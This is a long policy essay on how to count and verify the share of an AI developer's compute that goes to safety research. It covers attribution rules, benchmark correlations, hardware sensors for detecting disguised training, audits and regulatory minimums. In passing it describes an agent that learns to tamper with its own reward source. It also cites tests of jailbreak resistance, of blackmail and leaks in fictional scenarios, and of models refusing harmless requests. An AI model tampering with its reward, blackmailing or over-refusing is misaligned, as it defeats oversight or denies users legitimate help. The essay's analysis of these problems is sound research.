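The same study shows how easily tests become training material. Its biology training used WMDP, a set of questions that other researchers had written to measure dangerous knowledge, and its hacking training used 264 challenges from competitions and similar sources. Wallace and colleagues also ran an internal model on some of the challenges and kept its successful attempts as examples for gpt-oss to imitate. The tasks, the software that grades them and the recorded attempts can all be used here for both testing and training. But imitating the attempts didn't improve gpt-oss, so an accountant shouldn't assume that reusable material is worth the compute used to produce it.

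A test can also affect a product without becoming training data. The researchers used one set of hacking problems, Cybench, to decide when to stop training, and kept professional-level challenges for the final measurement. A product team could use a test in the same way to choose among saved versions of a model. If several versions are equally useful and the team picks the one that best resists misuse, the test serves safety. Using a hacking test to find the version that programs best serves capability, even if the safety team paid for the test. Either way, the safety team still has to measure the chosen version on fresh problems, and that compute counts only toward safety.

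### Where only part of the work is shared

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model. *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, a forum essay, argues that their tools will speed up development by helping developers understand what they are building. The same finding then serves both safety and capability, though the benefit to capability may come much later. Suppose a team uses 50,000 hours of compute to discover why a model sometimes ignores its instructions, and two years later another team uses the discovery to shorten training. Nobody could have predicted that saving, so the original work was safety research, judged by what the team knew at the time. The saving still belongs in any estimate of how much safety work has helped capability. But the accounts would never be final if the original compute were reclassified whenever somebody used an old result.

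Researchers also train flawed models on purpose. One example in the RLHF discussion is an agent whose environment contains the source of its own reward. The agent learns to tamper with that source, and the researcher then adds a penalty to stop it. Nobody would sell the tampering agent, so the compute that produced it is safety compute. The penalty may also be useful to a product team, because an agent that cheats its grader learns to score well without doing the work. The runs that develop and test the penalty can therefore be shared between safety and capability. Another commenter objects that the most realistic imitation of a dangerous future system would need some of that system's abilities, so building it would directly advance capability. Researchers can reduce this problem by planting flaws in existing models where possible.

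A conversation with a customer can produce an answer, evidence of how people misuse the model, and training data. If the customer would have received the answer anyway, the other two uses add only the compute for their own processing. The answer can then count as serving, the review for misuse as safety, and the filtering and training as capability. This doesn't work if the developer gives away access mainly to collect conversations, because the serving is then done for research. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for regulation, similarly warns that a company required to devote most of its compute to customers could evade the rule by training on their logs, or by having an outside firm generate training data as a "customer" and send it back. The proposals would ban both.

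### Can test scores tell safety from capability?

A better score on a safety test doesn't by itself show that a training run served safety, because a more capable model may do better on the test without any safety work. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this happens.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning and rescaled each test to the same average and spread. They found the weighted combination of tests along which the models differed most (the first principal component), which captured 71% of the variation, and used it as each model's capability score. For each safety test, they calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on that test and their ranking by capability. A correlation of 1 means that the orders are identical, −1 that they are reversed, and 0 that they are unrelated. In the table,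 a higher test score always means a safer model.

| Safety test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
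| Calibration error | Being as confident as its accuracy justifies | 0.20 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get around safety training | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking dangerous knowledge | −0.88 |

Scores on about half the safety tests correlated closely with capability. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. A developer could advertise an ordinary improvement on one of those safety tests as progress in safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

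The way a test is scored can matter as much as its subject. Calibration error had a correlation of 0.20, but another common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had one of 0.96. For a model that always states the same confidence in its answers, the reason is easy to see:

Brier score = (accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

A lower score is better. A model that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time scores 0 + 0.24. One that is 90% confident and right 90% of the time scores 0 + 0.09. Both are perfectly calibrated, so their first term is 0, but the second scores better because it is right more often.

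These correlations depend on which models the researchers chose. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) summarised the study, and a reader called shash42 replied that newer models tend to be more capable and may also have had more safety training. That could produce a correlation even if capability did nothing for safety. A developer could also lower a test's correlation by including more models with strong safety training. adamk agreed that the correlations don't prove a causal link and may change with new training methods, but defended them as a starting point for finding problems that making models larger won't solve by itself. adamk and colleagues were partly worried that the compute budget for safety may be small if AI takes over AI research, and they don't want developers to use it up on work that amounts to raising general ability.

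Later studies support the warning, though not for every safety property. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 tests. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability tests, positively or negatively, than to other tests of the same safety property. In one bias test, a passage mentions a man and a woman who go to the gym together, and the model must answer which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model may pick the man, but so may a model that reasons badly, and accuracy on this test tracked reasoning tests more closely than it tracked other bias tests. Refusal was an exception. Models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often, which a single measure of ability can't explain.

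Results for agents vary more. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that models' scores on two knowledge tests correlated at 0.60 with success at ordinary customer-service tasks, but at only 0.08 with resistance to jailbreaks and −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. With more models, the correlation was 0.34 for jailbreaks and −0.16 for blackmail and leaks, though these changes could be chance. An apparent trade-off between two safety tests also disappeared when they tested 18 models instead of seven, so anyone using such correlations needs a large set of models. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether agents tend to misuse dangerous abilities, reports a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and a popular measure of general quality.

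There is also no single safety score to compare with the capability score. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reuses Ren and colleagues' data on tests that are weakly related to capability. Many of these tests also had little relation to one another, apart from three jailbreak tests.

None of these correlations can be used as a share of compute. Scores on a test of dangerous knowledge correlate closely with capability, as they should, but running the test on a finished model may not improve the product. A project on jailbreaks may improve scores unrelated to capability and also produce software that speeds up all later training. Correlations are more useful for checking a developer's claims. If a developer's only evidence that a training run served safety is a higher score on ETHICS or TruthfulQA, it should show that the score rose more than would be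 expected from the model's general improvement.

### Four rules for a million hours

Suppose the invented developer runs a worst-case test like OpenAI's, using 1.0 million of the 2 million hours it has for safety research. The test produces training tasks that save 0.6 million hours on the product. Doing the two jobs separately would have taken 1.6 million hours instead of 1.0 million.

The simplest rule is to classify compute by its stated purpose. The developer launched the project as a safety test, so all 1.0 million hours count as safety compute.

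Another rule is to attribute to safety only the compute it added. Without the test, the developer would have used 0.6 million hours on the product, so the test raised its total by 0.4 million. Under this rule, 0.4 million hours are attributed to safety and 0.6 million to capability.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, is the average of what each purpose adds over all the orders in which they could arrive:

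1. If safety arrives first, it needs the whole test and adds 1.0 million hours. The product then gets its tasks free and adds nothing.
2. If the product arrives first, it adds 0.6 million hours. Safety then adds the remaining 0.4 million.
3. Safety's average is (1.0 + 0.4) ÷ 2 = 0.7 million, and the product's is (0 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 0.3 million.

Dean and Larsen's stricter rule counts the whole test as capability research because it helped the product, so safety gets nothing.

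The last column of the table assumes a developer that wants to report as much safety compute as possible.

| Rule | Safety, million hours | Capability, million hours | What it rewards | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | 1.0 | 0 | Running safety tests and reusing whatever they produce | Give a product project a safety purpose |
| Only what safety added | 0.4 | 0.6 | Safety work of no use to the product | Understate the saving, or delay reuse until the account closes |
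| Shapley value | 0.7 | 0.3 | Sharing work, since each purpose pays less than it would alone | Understate the saving, or list one safety purpose as several |
| Any benefit to capability | 0 | 1.0 | Keeping safety work apart from product work | Put everything the product uses into one small, separate job |

Counting only what safety added can cause waste. If the developer has promised a certain amount of safety compute, reusing the tasks for the product lowers its safety total by 0.6 million hours, which it must then make up elsewhere. It might prefer to create new tasks for the product, using another 0.6 million hours. The strict rule strengthens this incentive because any reuse removes the whole million hours from the safety total. The Shapley value halves the reduction from 0.6 million hours to 0.3 million.

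The Shapley value depends on how many purposes the developer lists. Suppose the developer says that the test served two safety purposes, deciding whether to release the model and designing safeguards, and that each required the whole test. With three purposes, there are now six possible orders. The product arrives first in two of them, so its average falls to 0.2 million hours and safety's total rises to 0.8 million. With five safety purposes, safety would get 0.9 million. The developer hasn't done any more safety work, so whoever uses this rule should fix the list of purposes in advance.

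Every rule except stated purpose requires someone to estimate whether, or how much, the test helped the product. The developer could train small models with and without the tasks and compare the compute they need, as Reflection did with changes to its recipe, but the estimate will be rough. If the saving could be from 0.2 to 0.9 million hours, the compute that safety added could be from 0.8 down to 0.1 million. The Shapley value subtracts only half the saving, so it would range from 0.9 to 0.55 million.

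The saving may even exceed the compute the test uses. If the tasks saved 1.5 million hours, subtracting them from the test's compute would assign safety −0.5 million hours. But the product team could have run the test itself with 1.0 million hours, so it would have needed at most that much on its own. With that limit, the Shapley value assigns 0.5 million hours to each purpose.

The frontier model is the largest shared item, and its training belongs to capability. Nobody would train a commercial model just to find out whether it was dangerous, since without the model there would be no danger to investigate. Applying the Shapley value mechanically gives an absurd result because it assumes that safety work alone would have justified training the model. Final training takes 10 million hours and the test another 1.0 million (ignoring the saving on the product). If safety is counted first, its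 share is both the model and the test, or 11 million hours. If it is counted last, its share is only the test. The average is 6 million hours, so half the product's training would count as safety. When researchers train a model only for safety experiments, its training does belong to safety.

A team's share of the cost is also a poor measure of how much it benefited. The product team gained tasks worth 0.6 million hours, however the cost is divided. A finance department can reasonably charge the two teams 0.7 and 0.3 million hours, but a regulator who wants to know how fast capability research is moving should count the full gain of 0.6 million, even if it was charged to the safety team.

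### Does safety need capability work?

Developers sometimes defend capability work by saying that safety research depends on it. They have a good case when the work uses existing models. Ren and colleagues found that sycophancy was worse in more capable models, so a researcher who studied only weak models would have underestimated it. Wallace and colleagues needed OpenAI's best training methods to imitate a strong attacker. But neither study required building a new frontier model.

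Showing that safety work needs the next model is harder. The best argument is that some failures may not appear until models are more capable. In the example of the agent that tampers with its reward, an imagined sceptic replies that the penalty won't work on stronger agents, because they could learn about their surroundings without visibly aiming at anything forbidden, then combine what they had learned. If that is right, only a stronger agent can test the penalty properly. But the sceptic could say the same about the stronger agent's results, so this argument would justify every further increase in capability.

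*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, another forum essay, argues that people who justify capability work as necessary for alignment should meet a higher standard of proof, because the few alignment researchers have little time to answer such arguments. It also cautions against the excuse that somebody else would soon have made the same advance. A fair standard would require the developer to name the safety question, explain why no existing model can answer it, and say how the answer would change its plans. Routine product work would not meet this standard, even if safety researchers later studied the product.

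Some abilities might help safety research more than capability research. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* discusses a project to improve models' conceptual reasoning, which is reasoning about questions whose answers nobody can look up, such as those in philosophy. The people behind the project expect it to be more useful for safety than for capability research. They could test this by giving the improved model to both kinds of researchers and measuring how much more work each group gets done.

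### Does safety work speed up capability?

*Safety isn't safety without a social model* claims that advances in safety and alignment almost always bring powerful AI sooner. The claim is plausible if very small effects count, because a model that developers understand and control better is usually easier to improve and sell. The size of the effect matters more, but the evidence about it is poor.

RLHF is probably the strongest example. The commenter who credited it with ChatGPT's success estimated that ChatGPT was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capability. Another participant replied that this was only 2% to 5% of the commenter's own estimate of yearly global AI investment, which was $200 billion to $500 billion. On that basis, the participant guessed that ChatGPT's release had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks. The first commenter thought the extra money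 would be three to five times as effective as other AI investment at hastening advanced AI, because more of it would go directly to that goal. If so, the effect could be several months. All these figures are guesses, and they concern the whole of ChatGPT, not RLHF alone.

The benefits credited to safety research also depend on what other companies would have done. If a rival would have developed RLHF a year later for commercial reasons, safety researchers only brought its benefits forward by a year. That can still be a large effect, as the essay's writer acknowledges.

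A given amount of spillover from safety work to capability matters less when a developer does more capability research. The AI Futures Project models a rule under which 70% of compute serves customers, 25% goes to safety and 5% to capability research. It assumes that the safety work helps capability as much as another 5% of compute would, so an hour of safety research does a fifth as much for capability as an hour of capability research. At that rate, the invented developer's 3 million safety hours would be worth 0.6 million hours of capability research, or 1.3% of the 45 million hours it uses for final training and experiments.

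Under the proposed rule, the same rate of spillover would double the effective compute for capability. In Gan's main scenario, the pace of research rises with the square root of compute, so capability research would go about 41% faster than you would expect from the rule's 5%. Gan also finds that a regulator loses little by fixing the shares before anyone knows how well safety research works, unless safety work also advances capability. The one-fifth rate is an unmeasured assumption, and the true rate probably differs greatly between a jailbreak test and a new training method. The AI Futures Project would rather make companies publish their safety work than rely on auditors to classify it, but also suggests that auditors could estimate what a company would gain by using the results in its products.

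Most safety work may therefore speed up capability slightly. As long as capability research uses many times as much compute as safety work, this speedup is a weak reason to do less safety work. If a government restricted capability research, the speedup would become a much stronger reason to choose safety projects carefully.

### When one figure is enough

All four rules give the same result when evaluators run a fixed test on a finished model and nobody uses the results to improve the product. There is no saving to divide, so all the compute counts as safety compute. This holds only if the evaluators keep the tasks and recorded attempts private and tell product teams only what they need to know to make the model safe. Adding a filter after a bad result doesn't make the test dual-purpose, but retraining the model often does, because retraining can change the model's usefulness as well as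 its safety.

The drawback of this separation is that engineers who can't read the records of a failed test may repeat the same dangerous mistake in the next model. Withholding the records makes most sense for final tests before release, when an uncontaminated result matters more than what engineers could learn from them. For tests during development, a developer may do better to share the records and accept that it can't assign the tests' compute to one purpose.

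An honest account of shared work gives a range for safety's share. The worst-case test adds between 0 and 1.0 million hours to the safety total, depending on the rule. Safety's share of preference training is even less certain. Suppose preference training takes 0.5 million of the 10 million hours of final training. Safety's share could be all 0.5 million, or almost nothing if the product would have needed the same training anyway.

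The invented developer's account lists 3 million hours for safety. Excluding the worst-case test because it helped the product leaves 2.0 million, while including the test and all the preference training gives 3.5 million. Safety's share of the developer's 48 million R&D hours is therefore between 4.2% and 7.3%. Using the Shapley value for the test and leaving out preference training would give 5.6%. Anthropic classifies work as capability if it advances safety and capability equally, which would tend to give a figure nearer the low end. If a rival reports 6% without saying how it divided shared work, readers can't tell whether the rival or the invented developer does more for safety.

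## Checking a developer's account from outside

Suppose the invented developer publishes its account, with 100 million H100-hours in total and 3 million for safety. An outsider can check the total fairly well. Checking the split between training and inference requires measurements at the data centre, and only someone who can read the developer's code and records can check the safety figure. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), an advisory brief, lists the amount of compute and its allocation to training or inference among what inspectors can verify now or soon. It also lists compliance with safety-testing protocols, but confirming that a developer ran a promised test is a narrower task than measuring how much of its compute served safety.

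| Evidence | What it shows | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Financial filings | Spending on compute, and the part spent on serving customers | The developer, though the law compels companies that sell shares to the public |
| Cloud providers' records | Which chips a developer rented, and for how long | Every provider it uses |
| Job logs and labels | What each job was for, according to the developer | The developer |
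| Auditors inside the company | Purpose, judged from code, outputs and interviews | The developer, which must give them deep access |
| Readings from the chips | Whether a chip is training a model | Whoever runs the machines, and chip makers if the readings must be tamper-proof |
| Current sensor on a chip's power cable | The same, without relying on the chip's own readings | Whoever controls access to the machines |
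| Power meter for a whole site | Whether a large training run is under way | The site's owner |

### Bills and logs

A developer that rents its chips can't use much more compute than it pays for, so its bills limit the total it can plausibly report. *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, in Hindustan Times, reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill nearly quadrupled between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Such a bill is hard to convert into chip-hours. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD without disclosing the proportions, and usually pays more per unit for compute it buys at short notice. The invented developer's $200 million would buy 100 million H100-hours at $2 each, but only 80 million at $2.50. Anthropic's R&D costs also combine training, research and internal use, so they don't show how much went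 to safety.

Cloud providers have more precise records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware and rates billing records as usable today. Providers already record the type of chip, the hours used and the network connections for billing and fraud detection. But each provider's records cover only its own machines, not chips that a developer runs itself. Anthropic has compute deals with at least eight suppliers, so an outsider would need records from all of them. Some suppliers also have a stake in the result, since Amazon and Google both invest in Anthropic and compete with it.

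Rental records don't show what a customer did with the chips. *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Anthropic was running Claude on a million of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips, mostly for inference. In the evenings Anthropic used some of them for training, then paused those runs during the day when customers needed more capacity. The bill for a million chips would be the same however Anthropic divided them between training and inference.

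Job logs would show the split, especially with the labels that Dean and Larsen propose, but the developer writes the logs. Comparing the logged hours with the hours on the bills would expose a missing job but not a mislabelled one. The United Nations brief suggests making logs hard to falsify, possibly with cryptography. For instance, the developer could give the auditor a digital fingerprint of each day's log. The fingerprint would no longer match if anyone edited the log later, but it wouldn't reveal a label that was false from the start.

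### Telling training from inference

Training and inference load a chip differently. To answer a question, a chip only runs the model forwards. In training, it also works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. It then updates the parameters, which mostly means moving data in memory, so the chip briefly draws less power. This cycle repeats throughout the run.

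Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded 930 five-second traces of the current while the chip trained or ran 17 open language models or did one of 25 kinds of non-AI work. A classifier trained on some of these traces separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. The researchers also recorded 680 traces of training that they had disguised in four ways. When they trained the classifier on three disguises and tested it on the fourth, it detected at least 99% of the training for three of the disguises and 48% to 88% for the hardest. Adding a rule raised the detection rate for the hardest disguise to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

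Chips also report readings about themselves, known as telemetry. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected nine of these readings once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, from nine types of Nvidia chip. They ran 93 training workloads (59 of them disguised), 40 inference workloads and 19 non-AI workloads (one table gives 16). Their classifier, which mostly judged half-minute stretches, detected 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. It averaged 95% accuracy against types of disguise it hadn't learned from, but caught as little as 43% of disguised training when the disguise exploited knowledge of an earlier version. It did best on disguised training spread over several chips, which is closer to what a large developer does, catching at least 99.6%.

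Telemetry needs no extra equipment, but an operator that controls the machines could report false readings. A cloud provider can get more reliable readings from a customer's use, because the customer doesn't control the underlying system that collects them. If a developer owns its machines, the readings would need protection built into the chips. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure meters, and that widespread use would take another four years. Current sensors avoid the risk of false reports by the operator because the auditor owns them, but somebody would have to install and guard them, and the invented developer has about 11,400 chips.

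In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested a way to check, from a chip's supply current, whether it is doing only the work its operator declared. Software learns what the current looks like during permitted work and raises an alarm when the current looks different, so it needs no examples of forbidden work. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 running a small language model with 168 million parameters. The check flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training, including disguised training. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

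That false-alarm figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the chip was idle for all but half an hour of those 8.8 hours. The half-hour of inference produced no false alarms, but it is too short to rule out a true rate of about six an hour. Alarms that correctly detect undeclared work also need investigating, and that work can be harmless, because undeclared scientific computing sets off the monitor as readily as hidden training does.

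The method depends on good recordings of the permitted work. When Kimpson recorded on only one day, the check flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. If the recordings leave out a declared workload, the monitor can raise constant alarms, which inspectors would notice. But if the recordings contain training, the monitor may learn to accept it and miss later training with no sign of trouble. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recordings and regularly test the monitor with training they know about. A company that serves many models would need many more recordings, and Kimpson didn't test the method at that scale.

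A single meter for a whole site would be much easier to install. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated one in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. Large training runs alternate between calculation and communication about once a second, so a meter that takes two readings a second can detect this rhythm. The detector caught at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute observations, with false alarms in 1% of observations without training. Only one of the eight disguises the researchers tried often defeated the detector. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of observation still caught at least 87% of the runs. In small experiments, this disguise also raised the compute needed to reach the same result by 93% to 267%. Nobody has confirmed these figures in a real data centre, and other equipment with a similar rhythm could set off the detector.

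An electricity company's ordinary records would be much less useful. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce international AI agreements, estimates that 10,000 H100s need about 10 megawatts, and the invented developer would use slightly more. Other large customers use similar amounts, so the size of the load doesn't identify a site as an AI data centre. A site that generates its own electricity may not appear in the records.

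### How much work a power reading can hide

Detecting that some training took place is easier than measuring how much computation an operator left out of its account. A meter measures only energy, and the energy used per operation depends on the numbers being multiplied, the number format and the chip's voltage. Suppose the declared work could have used anywhere from 80 to 100 megawatt-hours, and cooling and other overheads from 10 to 15. A reading of 115 could mean that the operator declared all its work, or that declared work and overheads used 90 and hidden work used the other 25.

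Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, derive a limit from this:

hidden operations ≤ (range of energy for declared work + range for overheads) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

The hidden work must also fit in the time the declared work leaves free. On Nvidia A100 chips, the researchers found that a power reading alone couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. (The figure can exceed 100% because the chip runs faster in some number formats than in the declared one.) This worst case may not be achievable, but they found a schedule that hid at least 41%. The limit fell to 5.9% when they assumed, along with other restrictions, that inspectors could rerun the declared work under the same conditions.

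Under that limit, the invented developer could still hide 5.9 million H100-hours, nearly twice its safety allocation. Power readings can help check the total, but they are too imprecise to replace bills and logs.

### Why most alarms may be false

A detector that is right 97% or 98% of the time can still be wrong about most of the work it flags. Assume that an auditor checks 100,000 intervals that a developer has declared as inference, and that 1% of them are really training. The detector catches 99% of training and raises a false alarm on 3% of inference:

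- Of the 1,000 training intervals, it flags 990.
- Of the 99,000 inference intervals, it flags 2,970.
- Of the 3,960 flagged intervals, only a quarter are training.

In Rahman and Tajdari's study, 97% of the flags were correct, mainly because well over half of the runs were training. But hidden training should be much rarer in a developer's declared inference. If only 0.1% of the intervals were training, about 3% of the flags would be correct.

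The number of alarms would also be unmanageable. The invented developer's 45 million serving hours contain 5.4 billion half-minute intervals, so a 3% false-alarm rate would produce about 160 million false alarms a year. Auditors could raise the alarm threshold, but they would then miss more training. Combining many readings works better, because a useful training run lasts much longer than half a minute.

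The simulated site meter shows how much this can help. Over a full day, it caught at least 87% of even the best-disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. If an auditor watched 1,000 such days and 10 of them contained hidden training, the meter would flag about nine of those and one day without any. But more readings won't remove an error that repeats. If a legitimate but unusual workload resembles training, the meter may flag it every time it runs.

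### Purpose leaves no known physical trace

Even a perfect detector couldn't check how much compute the developer reports using for safety. A safety evaluation is usually inference, so it looks like answering a customer or writing synthetic data for the next model. When a developer fine-tunes a model to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it, the work is training and looks like product development. Suppose the invented developer relabelled 1 million hours of synthetic data generation as safety evaluation. Its reported safety share of R&D would rise from about 6% to 8%, but no sensor reading would change.

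Sensors can't show whether a training run produced a better model. Kimpson's check flagged a run that discarded all its updates, just as it flagged ordinary training.

Auditors therefore have to judge purpose from other evidence. For a job labelled as a safety evaluation, they could read the code and prompts to check whether it tests for the stated danger, then look for a decision that depended on the result. They would also have to follow the log's pointers to later jobs to see whether anyone trained a product on the tasks or the recorded attempts, which would make the job dual-purpose. That training may happen months later, so one visit isn't enough.

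Instead of examining every job this closely, auditors could pick chip-hours at random from the safety line and review the job behind each one, which makes large jobs more likely to come up. If 10% of the hours were mislabelled, a sample of 30 would include at least one of them about 96% of the time. If only 1% were, auditors would need a sample of about 300 for a similar chance. But they must be able to recognise a false label, and they also have to sample the serving and experiments lines to find safety work or research listed in the wrong place.

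The AI Futures Project prefers mandatory publication of safety work to judgements of this kind, because a company knows far more about its research than a regulator does. If a company used the compute set aside for published safety work on capability research instead, it would be paying for research that its rivals could also use. But the company might keep its best production code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing it, which would make the experiments less relevant to its real models.

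### Giving auditors access without exposing secrets

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors interview AI developers' staff and see non-public information, including how the developers allocate compute, train models and make safety decisions. Of the proposal's four levels of assurance, the lowest matches the best current practice, and the second relies less on what the company tells the auditors. Only the highest would let auditors rule out serious deception, and the top two aren't yet feasible. For now, auditors can find careless labelling and make deception harder, but they can't rule out a determined effort to mislead.

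Whistleblowers could cover part of that gap, since falsely labeling millions of hours would probably require several employees to cooperate. The AI Futures Project suggests that employee interviews, backed by harsh penalties, might be enough to verify a company's compute shares, though it would still prefer auditors with the access of a privileged employee. Some developers may accept a version of this. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a commitment to have evaluators inside the company even if its rivals don't.

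The developer's concern that auditors would learn its trade secrets is a weak reason to withhold totals, because a rival learns little from knowing that 6% of research compute went to safety. It is a much better reason to protect the job logs, from which a rival could learn which ideas the developer had tried and which had failed. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few auditors, on the company's premises and under strict confidentiality agreements. AI systems could summarise some records so that no outsider reads the originals. The public would get a redacted report, while the board and sometimes regulators would get the full one. A waiting period before auditors could take jobs in the industry would also help. Companies already share secrets with financial auditors and potential buyers on similar terms.

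Redaction could also hide a weak audit. The public version should at least include the compute totals, the rules for classifying jobs, the sample size and the number of labels the auditors changed. None of these would reveal how to build a model.

Users' privacy needs separate protection. Auditors can check most serving hours from token counts and access keys without reading any conversations. But to find out whether the developer trained on customers' conversations, someone must compare those conversations with the training data. The auditors could run their own search program on the developer's machines and take away only the number of matches.

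Monitoring hardware raises similar concerns. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, think secure chips could report how much compute a job used without revealing the model or its data. They also warn that careless design could help governments spy on citizens. Rahman and Tajdari argue that their telemetry protects privacy because it contains no text, data or model weights. But Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies in which researchers used physical signals to work out a model's design or reconstruct users' text.

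Recording fewer sensor readings would reduce the risk of revealing private information. Gargiulo and Kulp's detector worked nearly as well with one reading in 256, so auditors have little reason to collect the rest. Someone should still test whether the readings they do collect reveal private information before auditors put sensors on machines that serve the public.

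## Writing the distinction into rules

In July 2023, OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than people. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said it never received anything close to that. The team drew on the company's ordinary compute budget, which managers reset every quarter, and its requests for more were routinely refused. In May 2024 the team's two leaders left and OpenAI disbanded it.

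Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI didn't respond to questions. But Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, wrote publicly that the team had at times been "struggling for compute".

One source told Kahn that OpenAI never explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth. Suppose the invented developer made the same promise when it had 100 million H100-hours a year. It would have to provide 80 million hours over four years at 20% a year, but only 20 million at 5% a year. If its capacity doubled every year, the 5 million hours due in the fourth year under the 5% reading would be 0.6% of its compute, because the promise covered only what it had secured at the start. Under the third reading, a shortage in the first year could not prove that it had broken the promise.

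The amount of compute a rule requires depends on both the share and the total it applies to. Gan mentions that in 2024 Yoshua Bengio and other researchers asked AI developers to put a third or more of their R&D budgets into safety and ethical use. If that minimum applied to compute, the invented developer would have to set aside 16 million of its 48 million R&D hours. A quarter of all its compute is a smaller share but amounts to more hours, 25 million.

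### Minimum shares

The AI Futures Project proposes that the US government require each leading developer to use at least 70% of its compute for serving outside customers and at least 25% for safety research. Everything else, including training new models, would have to fit into the remaining 5%. A developer could also meet the safety minimum by donating compute to safety non-profits.

Under a safety minimum, the regulator normally has to decide which research is really about safety. The AI Futures Project would replace most of that judgement with a publication requirement. The developer would have to publish the results of everything it ran on the safety allocation, and nearly all the code, so any capability research it did there would also help its rivals. Regulators would approve some exceptions in advance, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, and researchers could ask auditors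 to allow others. The auditors would see the full records and make sure the developer published any advance in capability.

Publication deters a company less if it can use a finding before its rivals. A developer with far more chips than anyone else may gain the most from a new training method even after publishing it. A developer that publishes a year late gets a year's head start, so the rule needs a deadline. Some safety results, such as records of successful attacks, are too dangerous to publish, so auditors would still have to judge the purpose of that work.

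These are reasons to start small. The AI Futures Project suggests a first safety minimum of about 5%, low enough that companies could use all of it for capability research without doing much harm. If the invented developer added 5 million hours disguised as safety work to its 45 million hours of capability research, that research would go about 5% faster, assuming its pace rises with the square root of compute. Regulators would adjust the publication rules until the allocation produced safety results without much capability progress, then raise the minimum to 25%.

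The customer minimum has a different weakness, which is that a developer could meet it by wasting compute. A developer that served customers with only 65% of its compute could reach the 70% minimum by turning off prompt caching or sending easy requests to its largest model. Any improvement that saved serving compute would push it back below the minimum. A regulator could reduce this incentive by counting idle chips towards the minimum, since an idle chip does no capability research either. The developer could then serve its customers efficiently, leave the freed chips idle and still meet the minimum.

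The table applies both minimums to the invented developer, in millions of H100-hours.

| Use | Now | Under the minimums |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 45 | 70 |
| Safety research and evaluation | 3 | 25 |
| Final training, experiments, and idle or failed time | 52 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

The remaining 5 million hours would have to cover work and losses that now take 52 million. Idle machines alone account for 5 million, so the rule has to specify whether the shares apply to all available hours or only to the hours that jobs used. Even with no idle time, final training on its present scale would take two years and leave no compute for experiments. Under the square-root assumption, capability research would slow to a third of its present pace. If the safety work helped capability as much as another 5 million hours would, as the AI Futures Project assumes, it would run at a little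 under half its present pace.

### Could a safety team use 25 million hours?

The hypothetical developer's safety compute would rise from $6 million to $50 million a year. Its trimmed regular tests and its worst-case test together take about 1.7 million hours, or 7% of the new allocation. The rest would pay for well over a hundred studies as large as the one that trained 26 models to compare how they handle long texts. The developer's current safety staff could hardly design that many studies and analyze the results properly.

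More compute would help some teams. Superalignment had only about 25 people, and one of Kahn's sources said a shortage of compute held back its more ambitious ideas. Other safety work can use more compute without many more people. For example, if customers' agents took a third of the 70 million serving hours, monitoring all of them at an overhead of 20% would take the developer 4.7 million hours. The rule would have to specify whether this monitoring counts as safety or as part of serving.

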